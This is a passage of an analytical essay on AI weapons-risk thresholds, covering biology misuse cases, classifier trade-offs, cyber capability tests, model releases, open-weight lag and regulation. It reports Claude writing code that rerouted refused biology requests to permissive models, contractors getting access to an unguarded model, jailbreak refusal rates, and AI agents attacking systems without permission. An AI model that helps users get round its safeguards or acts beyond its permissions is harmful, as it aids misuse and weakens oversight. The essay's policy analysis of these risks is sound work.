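A second failure affected the same platforms. Some contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that gave them access to other models. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview running without biological classifiers. After an outsider tipped it off in April 2026, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes, and no model weights were lost.

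### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September threat report gives a rare view of safeguards applied to real users. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

| Research | What the safeguards stopped | What Claude still helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Help with a grant application | Editing later research documents |
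| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Use of Anthropic's stronger models for this work | Planning studies, analysing data and writing up results, on two weak models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade immunity | Nothing | Drafting a whole grant application in about an hour, on Opus 5 |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Very little | Building a catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them |
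| Redesigning toxins | Very little | Design work, and progress reports that kept the substances' identities vague |

The classifiers worked best on the kind of research that Anthropic had built them to block. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks, but only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, and much less of it than a stronger model would have given. In terms of the 24-month project, the safeguards kept the speed-up low but did not eliminate it.

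The mosquito-borne virus case was less encouraging. The user worked through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and already used a competitor's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's developer returned and changed the service to send biology requests to other, more permissive models. The developer presented this change to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

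Claude drafted the smallpox-related application because the application proposed to weaken a virus, which is useful for vaccines. But knowing which genes help a virus evade immunity also helps someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability. The classifier didn't block the two toxin projects because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were scientists working on new molecules that might become medicines or poisons.

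Anthropic doesn't claim any of the scientists meant harm. The same experiment can help make a vaccine or a weapon, and a capable attacker would describe it as vaccine research. Even the scientist running the experiment may not know its purpose. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Anthropic therefore relied partly on circumstances. The mosquito-borne virus research was to take place at a military institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. In the last case, the user told Claude to keep the descriptions vague. Such signs justify a closer look, but honest scientists also work at military institutes and keep unpublished results secret. For both toxin projects, Anthropic said it imposed the bans because Claude was used from a country where the company doesn't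 offer its service, which is much easier to prove than intent to build a weapon.

The cases are also a poor test of the safeguards for CB-1. All the users were working scientists, while CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and it can't describe misuse it failed to detect. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as hostile, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

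The cases also don't show how much faster the scientists worked. An hour is very short for a grant application, but nobody knows how long this one would have taken without Claude, or whether writing it was a bottleneck in the research.

### Honest scientists and trusted access

Since classifiers can't reliably detect intent, a company that wants to block dangerous dual-use research has to block much legitimate research as well. Mowshowitz complained about Fable 5 diverting biology questions, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers over the same behavior. Anthropic says that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

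In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the classifier to let through more everyday questions about health, education and clinical work. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5 by about 85%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement doesn't include how many it missed. Fable 5 continued to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

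Trusted access is meant to help scientists whose work is limited by the safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved scientists versions of its models with looser restrictions on biology. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* described the program as invitation-only in September. By the time Anthropic published *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply.

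The earlier rule for when safeguards are worthwhile can show what such a scheme might achieve. Suppose misuse would cause 50 units of harm if the model is past the threshold, and broad safeguards would prevent 40 of them. The safeguards also burden honest users by 5 units. A trusted-access scheme removes 4 of those 5 units, but running it adds 0.5. A few attackers pass the vetting, so the safeguards now prevent only 38 units of harm.

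| | Without trusted access | With trusted access |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if the model is past the threshold | 40 | 38 |
| Cost of the safeguards | 5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest chance that justifies the safeguards | 12.5% | 3.9% |

If there is a 10% chance that the model is past the threshold, the broad safeguards are worth having only with the scheme. This result depends on how well the vetting works. If it let through enough attackers to reduce the harm prevented from 40 units to 10, the safeguards with the scheme would be worth having only if the chance were at least 15%, and the company would do better without the scheme.

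The five biology cases suggest that vetting will be hard. The bird flu researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, and several of the other projects had state support. Checking only that applicants are real scientists would let such people through. A stricter check would favour large, well-known institutions over small laboratories, new companies and scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service.

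Approved accounts are also attractive targets. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that outsiders could use hidden instructions to hijack an exempt AI agent for weapons work. According to rud.is, one of its arguments is that people already have a financial reason to hijack agents for free computing, but nobody is known to have done so on a large scale. Stealing an account's key is simpler. In one cyber case in Anthropic's threat report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. A trusted-access scheme therefore has to keep monitoring users after approving them, for changes in their research and for signs that someone else is using the account.

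## Cyber weapons, where speed can be timed directly

Testers can run a cyber attack from start to finish in a simulated network and time every stage, which they can't safely do with a biological weapon. They can also repeat the attack as often as they like.

AI is also increasing the danger faster in cyber than in other fields. CSIS gives two main reasons. Models can work directly with code and networks, without waiting for materials, and developers train them heavily on coding because it is easy to check whether a program works.

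### Fewer physical limits

In the invented 24-month weapons project, 10 months of physical work limited the speed-up to a factor of 2.4. Suppose a cyber attack takes a person 20 hours, including one hour waiting for an employee to log in. AI can't shorten that hour, so by the same formula it could speed up the attack by a factor of up to 20.

The people running an attack can also limit its speed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. If that work would have taken 80–90% of the campaign's time without AI, even an instant AI could have made the campaign only 5 to 10 times as fast, because people still had to do the rest. Attackers may also go slowly on purpose, since a burst of activity could set off alarms.

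AI can also let one person carry out more attacks. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. Timing each attack would miss most of the danger from this increase in the number of attacks.

### High and Critical in cyber

OpenAI's definitions use the terms "exploit" and "zero-day exploit". An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so the maker has had zero days to fix it.

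| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| High | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. This includes automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. |
| Critical | Find and exploit zero-day flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. |

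Neither definition includes a time limit, so a model that needed a month to break into a well-protected system could still be Critical. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025) describes High more broadly and also includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. A large boost to human attackers fits that description better than it fits the formal definition.

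According to Jackson and colleagues, the 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk for cyber if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks, for example by more than halving the time they needed. OpenAI later dropped this test, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. The test would have been fairly easy to run, but doubling the speed of a few tasks would not double the speed of a whole attack. Magic, a smaller AI developer, instead included among its criteria a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker must spend to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure.

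### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated attack called The Last Ones. The institute estimates that its 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 7 of 10.

A small gain in reliability at each step could explain this seemingly huge improvement. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 95.1% of steps to finish the attack 20% of the time, and at 98.9% to finish it 70% of the time. A company that tested only whole attacks might therefore see a model go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding within one or two releases, whereas scoring individual steps would give it more warning.

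Ten attempts are also too few for a precise comparison. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time.

CSIS cites the institute's May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves has been doubling every few months. Testers measure this length by how long the task would take a person. If it doubled every four months, it would grow from one hour to eight hours in a year.

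### Why a longer task is not a speed-up

The length of the tasks a model can complete does not determine how much it speeds up work. A model might complete a task that takes a person 20 hours, but need 20 hours to do it, a speed-up of 1. Another model might be unable to complete tasks longer than an hour but finish an hour-long task in a minute, a speed-up of 60.

To calculate a speed-up, testers need to know how long each attempt takes and how often it fails. Suppose every attempt at the 20-hour attack takes a model four hours, whether or not it succeeds, and the attacker keeps trying until one works:

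| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average time to the first success | Speed-up over a person who needs 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 hours | 1 |
| 70% | 5.7 hours | 3.5 |

Each attempt by the less reliable model takes four hours, a fifth of the time a person needs, but only 20% of attempts succeed, so the model saves no time on average. If an attacker ran ten copies at once, however, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded within four hours.

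In a real network, about eight of the ten copies would fail, and any of them could alert the defenders. In a simulation without defenders, failed copies only use up computing power, so the results could make attackers look faster than they would be. Testers could correct for this by adding defenders and timing how long the attack goes unnoticed.

Evaluators also need to time the people involved. Somebody has to choose a target, set up the model and decide what to do with the stolen data, and may have to step in when the model gets stuck. For comparison, timing several people without the model is more reliable than estimating that a person needs 20 hours. Skilled attackers already have software that automates part of the work, so the most useful trial would time experts with their usual tools, similar experts with the model, and the model alone. Repeating the runs with the model's safeguards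 on would measure the speed-up that remains.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, think that even good tests of ability are not enough to set a threshold. The risk from the same ability can be manageable or intolerable, depending on who can use it and how well the targets are protected. They also object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, when the evidence supports only probabilities. And they worry that thresholds for spectacular new attacks do not cover small improvements to common attacks.

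They propose using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of the factors that affect a risk. Each factor has a probability, and links between factors show how one changes the chances of another. In an invented example with three factors, a model can write a working exploit for 80% of known flaws. If safeguards let 5% of attackers use this ability, and 30% of targets haven't fixed the flaw, an attack has a 1.2% chance of success (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3). If somebody publishes the model's weights, so that all attackers can use the ability, and 60% of targets haven't fixed the flaw, the chance is 48% (1 × 0.8 × 0.6). The risk is 40 times as high, although the model's benchmark score is the same.

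A company can update such a network when it learns something new. If it found that 20% of attackers were getting past the safeguards instead of 5%, the first figure would rise from 1.2% to 4.8%. The company could then act even though the model hadn't improved.

The method doesn't supply the probabilities, though. Estimates of how many attackers exist and what they want are uncertain in cyber too, although frequent attacks provide much more data than there is for bioterrorism. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the method on phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving away passwords or money, but don't propose a definitive threshold. Phishing is probably an easier case than a new kind of attack on a power grid, because there is plenty of data on it.

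### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the weights.

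On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI ruled that Astra was Critical. By then it had much more direct evidence than companies can get in biology. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In tests led by experts, it also combined previously unknown flaws to break through the protections of a browser and an operating system.

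Testers could let Astra attack real software without harming anyone, then report the flaws to the software's makers. Such tests can show that a model has passed a cyber threshold, whereas Anthropic's rulings on biology mostly rest on being unable to rule out that a model has passed one. The first Critical condition requires exploits in "many" well-protected systems, but the announcement describes only a few. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole.

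The announcement says Astra needed far fewer tokens, the chunks of text a model writes, which is the closest it comes to measuring speed. If an exploit takes 2 million tokens and the model writes 100 a second, writing them takes about 5.6 hours. Halving the tokens would halve that time, but not the time spent running programs and waiting for results.

OpenAI then had to guard against both malicious users and Astra acting without permission. A threshold for human misuse does not cover AI agents entering real systems without a malicious user, as they did in 2026 incidents such as the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, made it more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and improved its monitoring across conversations. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6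 Sol.

The real improvement may be smaller. OpenAI explains in its system card that its fixed jailbreak tests use prompts designed to beat earlier models, so those models are expected to score lower. But the system card's tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public version, so fewer jailbreaks should work in practice than in the tests.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it limited the general version to defensive tasks, such as checking code for flaws, and blocked it from writing exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber features first. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers in its programme for approved defenders. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks that seemed unrelated to security.

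OpenAI has since introduced an even stronger cyber model, which its 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes as trained to find and exploit flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. OpenAI rated it Critical too, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, and released it only to selected partners and defenders. By then, OpenAI had been rewriting its framework for almost three months but still used the same two levels. On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Each model must now pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

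### The race between attack and repair

A software flaw does harm only if attackers exploit it before users install a fix. The software's maker has to write the fix first, and AI can speed up the writing much more easily than the installation.

Suppose attackers and a software maker learn about a flaw on the same day. Without AI, attackers need 20 days to write an exploit and the maker needs 10 days to release a fix. Once the fix is out, half of the still-vulnerable computers get it every 10 days. The last column of the table gives the average time a computer stays vulnerable after the exploit is ready.

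| Who has AI that works four times as fast | Exploit ready | Fix released | Computers still vulnerable when the exploit is ready | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 20 | Day 10 | 50% | 7.2 days |
| Attackers | Day 5 | Day 10 | 100% | 19.4 days |
| Both | Day 5 | Day 2.5 | 84% | 12.1 days |
| Both, but the maker starts 20 days earlier | Day 5 | 17.5 days before attackers start | 21% | 3.0 days |

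Giving both sides the same AI leaves users worse off than if neither side had it, because users don't install the fix any faster. A head start for the defenders more than makes up for this. However, a fix shows attackers where to look for the flaw. If attackers started work as soon as the maker released the fix, the exposure in the last row would rise from 3.0 days to 10.2.

Meta used this race to define one of its cyber thresholds. Under its previous framework, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, a model crossed the threshold if it could find and exploit critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". The zero-days had to be ones that would take expert teams at least a month to find, on average. This threshold depends on the speed of both attackers and defenders, so better defences could keep the same model below it.

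In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, published in August 2026, OpenAI argues that trusted defenders should have strong models before attackers use AI on a large scale. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives examples of what such defenders have achieved. The European Union's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws, all now fixed, in software used by EU institutions. Poland's emergency response team used the models to help find six flaws in one manufacturer's router software, and the fixes stopped attacks that the team had already observed. Some attackers had apparently found flaws in the router software before the team did. OpenAI chose these examples, and they don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI.

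Defenders also have to find out what an intruder did. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack in hours instead of days.

Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage because attackers can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Figures from August support the complaint. In tests described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the Daybreak Blue version answered 2% of advanced cyber requests, compared with 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol and 95% for the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

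This matters less for reviewing code and writing fixes, which make up much of defence and don't require an exploit. But defenders often need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real or that a fix works. Daybreak Red, the stricter programme's other tier, allows such work for approved users. Opening it to more people would help more defenders, but it would also make misuse of approved accounts more likely. OpenAI has added stricter identity checks for GPT-6 Cyber and restricts the riskiest tools to approved network addresses.

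Early access also helps only if defenders can repair flaws as fast as they find them. In a US government competition cited by CSIS, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced only 11 fixes. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 per flaw, and OpenAI also prepared fixes. But if Linux's maintainers could check 10 fixes a day (a hypothetical rate), they would need three months to check them all.

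Accounts differ on how far the repairs had progressed in early November. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says all the flaws had been reported and patched, while Business Today says Firefox's maker had only started releasing updates. Even a released update doesn't protect people who haven't installed it.

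## Whether one developer's safeguards reduce the danger, and what obliges it to act

One company's safeguards do little good if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. The case for adding safeguards at a threshold therefore depends on three premises:

1. Malicious users who can't get past the safeguards can't get equally good help elsewhere.
2. The safeguards start working before malicious users get the help.
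3. The developer will add the safeguards even if they cost it money or customers.

One developer's safeguards can reduce the danger even if the premises are only partly true. If half the attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, safeguards that would otherwise prevent 80% of the harm still prevent 40%.

### How far downloadable models trail

An attacker's most obvious alternative is a downloadable model, one whose developer has published the weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months. The estimate is based on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

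For each day, Epoch took the best downloadable model and found the most recent date when the best model in the world was not significantly better. This test favors downloadable models, and requiring them to have the higher score would raise the average lag to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

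Even six months may understate how far downloadable models lag. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside services that may degrade them. In cyber, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

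Neither of Epoch's indexes measures biology separately, so the lag in help with biological weapons could be shorter or longer. Claude Opus 4, the first model to get Anthropic's stronger safeguards, scores 143 on the general index. Two months after its release, Alibaba published a downloadable version of Qwen3-235B that scores 146. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but attackers probably had an alternative of similar general ability by July 2025, though the scores don't show whether it knew as much virology.

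Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as useful as possible for biological misuse. The copy still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below High. But much stronger downloadable models have appeared since, mostly from Chinese developers. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frontier safety policies did not include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Their models may still have some safeguards, but outsiders had no published thresholds to hold these companies to.

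### Safeguards that stay behind

A downloaded model, like stolen weights, runs on the user's own machine, beyond the reach of the developer's classifiers, reviewers and bans. If the developer discovers a jailbreak, it can't fix the copies that people already have.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them by training it further on examples of compliance. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection. But the developer has to do the filtering before it publishes the model, and an attacker can choose a model whose developer didn't.

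Attackers can also use hosted models with weaker safeguards, and some services automatically pass refused requests to such models. The help available to a well-informed attacker therefore depends on the most capable poorly guarded model, whether hosted or downloadable. Beginners may not know which model that is, so safeguards on the most popular models are probably more effective against them.

### What a few months' delay is worth

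Safeguards on closed models delay attackers even if downloadable models soon catch up. Suppose someone starts the hypothetical 24-month project on the day a company releases a well-guarded model. They work without AI until an equally good downloadable model appears, then switch to it. As before, the model makes planning four times as fast and troubleshooting twice as fast, and the attacker has a 5% chance each month of being stopped.

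| When the downloadable model appears | Project length (months) | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.5 | 45% |
| After 4 months | 18.5 | 39% |
| After 8 months | 21 | 34% |
| Never | 24 | 29% |

A four-month lag removes about 40% of the increase in the chance of finishing, and an eight-month lag removes about 70%. An attacker who starts after the downloadable model appears gets its full speed-up, but by then the best closed models have improved, and their safeguards keep the attacker from getting the newest help.

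The delay is more useful if defenders act during it. Suppose that DNA suppliers will start reliable screening 12 months after the closed model's release. Without safeguards, attackers can use the model's help for those 12 months. Safeguards that delay this help by four months would cut that to 8 months. If the suppliers needed five years, the same delay would shorten the dangerous period only from 60 months to 56. A developer that justifies its safeguards by the delay they create should therefore be able to name the defences it is waiting for and say when they will be ready.

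The lag doesn't seem to be disappearing. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

### Acting too early

Anthropic and OpenAI add safeguards when they can't rule out the danger, so that they don't act too late. This caution matters even more for downloadable models, because a company can't take back weights it has published, while it can still strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts.

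Adding safeguards too early also does harm, because they block honest biologists and may weaken later warnings. Suppose a company adds safeguards to ten models, each with a 10% chance of being past the threshold. On average, nine of them are below it. If the company presents each decision as a warning, governments will receive an average of nine false warnings for every correct one, and may ignore the correct one.

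Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act. But in February 2026 it wrote that its uncertainty about whether models had crossed the thresholds made "a weak external case" for wider action. It had supported Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found those results ambiguous too.

A company can reduce this problem by saying whether it is taking a precaution or giving a warning. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and in September it said that Astra was Critical. Governments could tell from the wording how strong the evidence was. Publishing an estimated probability would be even better.

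The cost of safeguards can also discourage developers from being honest about whether a model has reached a threshold. GovAI reports that one argument for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy was that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached the higher thresholds, since this would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is an argument for adding cheap safeguards early and requiring stronger evidence for expensive ones.

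Companies can also develop safeguards before they need them, which doesn't burden honest users until the safeguards are switched on. For example, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. By Anthropic's own assessment in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system.

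### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's main reason against pausing alone was a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the world could end up less safe.

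Whether this argument works depends, as with downloadable models, on whether attackers have an equally good alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless competitor's model lets attackers cause 10 units of harm a year, while attackers limited to Anthropic's guarded model could cause only 2. As long as the competitor's model is available, attackers use that one, so a pause by Anthropic prevents no harm. If Anthropic's research would have reduced the harm from the competitor's model by a tenth, the pause adds 1 unit. But if no competitor has a comparable model, the pause prevents 2 units.

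The argument is a much weaker reason to drop ordinary safeguards, because classifiers and vetting burden a company far less than a pause would and don't make it fall far behind. Anthropic plans to keep these safeguards whatever its competitors do. It moved more demanding measures, such as security against most state hackers, to its recommendations for the whole industry.

The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. GovAI points out that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. In 2023, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the clause to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore start from a high standard and lower it if competitors didn't match it. Now it starts from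 a lower standard and commits to raising it in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
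| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

These commitments add little to the rules on weapons. "Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would not require a delay. The table also leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have such models and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor careful competitors to match, so it hasn't committed to a delay. Anthropic also decides for itself which situation applies, and admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

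The policy does place some checks on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the risk report. In the report, Anthropic must also acknowledge significant risks from its own models, even if those models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in situations that the table doesn't cover.

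Researchers at GovAI disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy at first but came to see it more positively. They still think that dropping the pledge to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit pledge would have damaged the company's reputation, and keeping it by pausing would have been a credible signal that the danger was real. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release won't get the same reaction. The researchers also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's new ones.

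One argument in Anthropic's defence is that a pledge it wouldn't keep is worse than an honest statement of what it will do. If Anthropic had relied on the escape clause instead, it would have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Another argument is that the new risk reports are valuable, and they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

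Both sides are partly right, but the collective action problem doesn't explain every missing commitment. GovAI suggests Anthropic could have promised a minimum budget or number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Such promises would be a small burden and wouldn't depend on what competitors do. There is some reason to think they would help, since Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better classifiers.

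### A pause without a pledge

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

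The delay is evidence that a developer will accept some losses without being obliged to. But Amodei called it proactive, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a model crossed a weapons threshold and the safeguards weren't ready. The delay also didn't hurt the company with investors, since its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. A pause that lost Anthropic a large proportion of its customers would be a harder test of its willingness to accept losses.

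Shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would know that. Amodei agrees that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

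### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, includes help with weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the definition covers a model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The risk qualifies if the model would contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

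The phrase "expert-level" describes the quality of the help, not how much time it saves. A model might save an expert months by handling only paperwork and still not meet the definition. It could meet the definition by solving laboratory problems as well as an expert, even if this saved little time.

Besides publishing and following a framework, large developers must send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state, according to a bill summary from the news organisation CalMatters. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of safeguards. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that developers don't have to reduce the risk at all.

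SB 53 gives the state some power over promises that companies used to make voluntarily. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework. That is a trivial sum for Anthropic, which investors valued at around $1.3 trillion in late November, though the publicity might hurt more. A company can also avoid fines by promising less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and Mowshowitz complains that the company keeps one document for the law and another "for real".

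New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the laws of California and Illinois, which concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Before the governor signed it, the bill set a narrower standard than California's. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the bill required a harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

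The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. Developers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary code of practice. The code's description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the harm they could do. A large speed-up could count as lowering the barriers, though the code sets no numerical threshold. Signatories must add safeguards and may go ahead with a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable, but they largely decide for themselves what is acceptable.

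These laws may not cover the downloadable models that attackers would use. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, below both limits. Yet it scores 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 143 for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought needed stronger safeguards. The Commission can classify models below its limit as systemic risks, but it can't recall copies already downloaded.

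The US Congress is considering a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could then stop a release even if the company's own framework allowed it. The draft would also override state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, focuses on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties for developers in those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress instead copied SB 53 and overrode anything stricter,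 states could no longer require the safeguards that SB 53 leaves to the companies.
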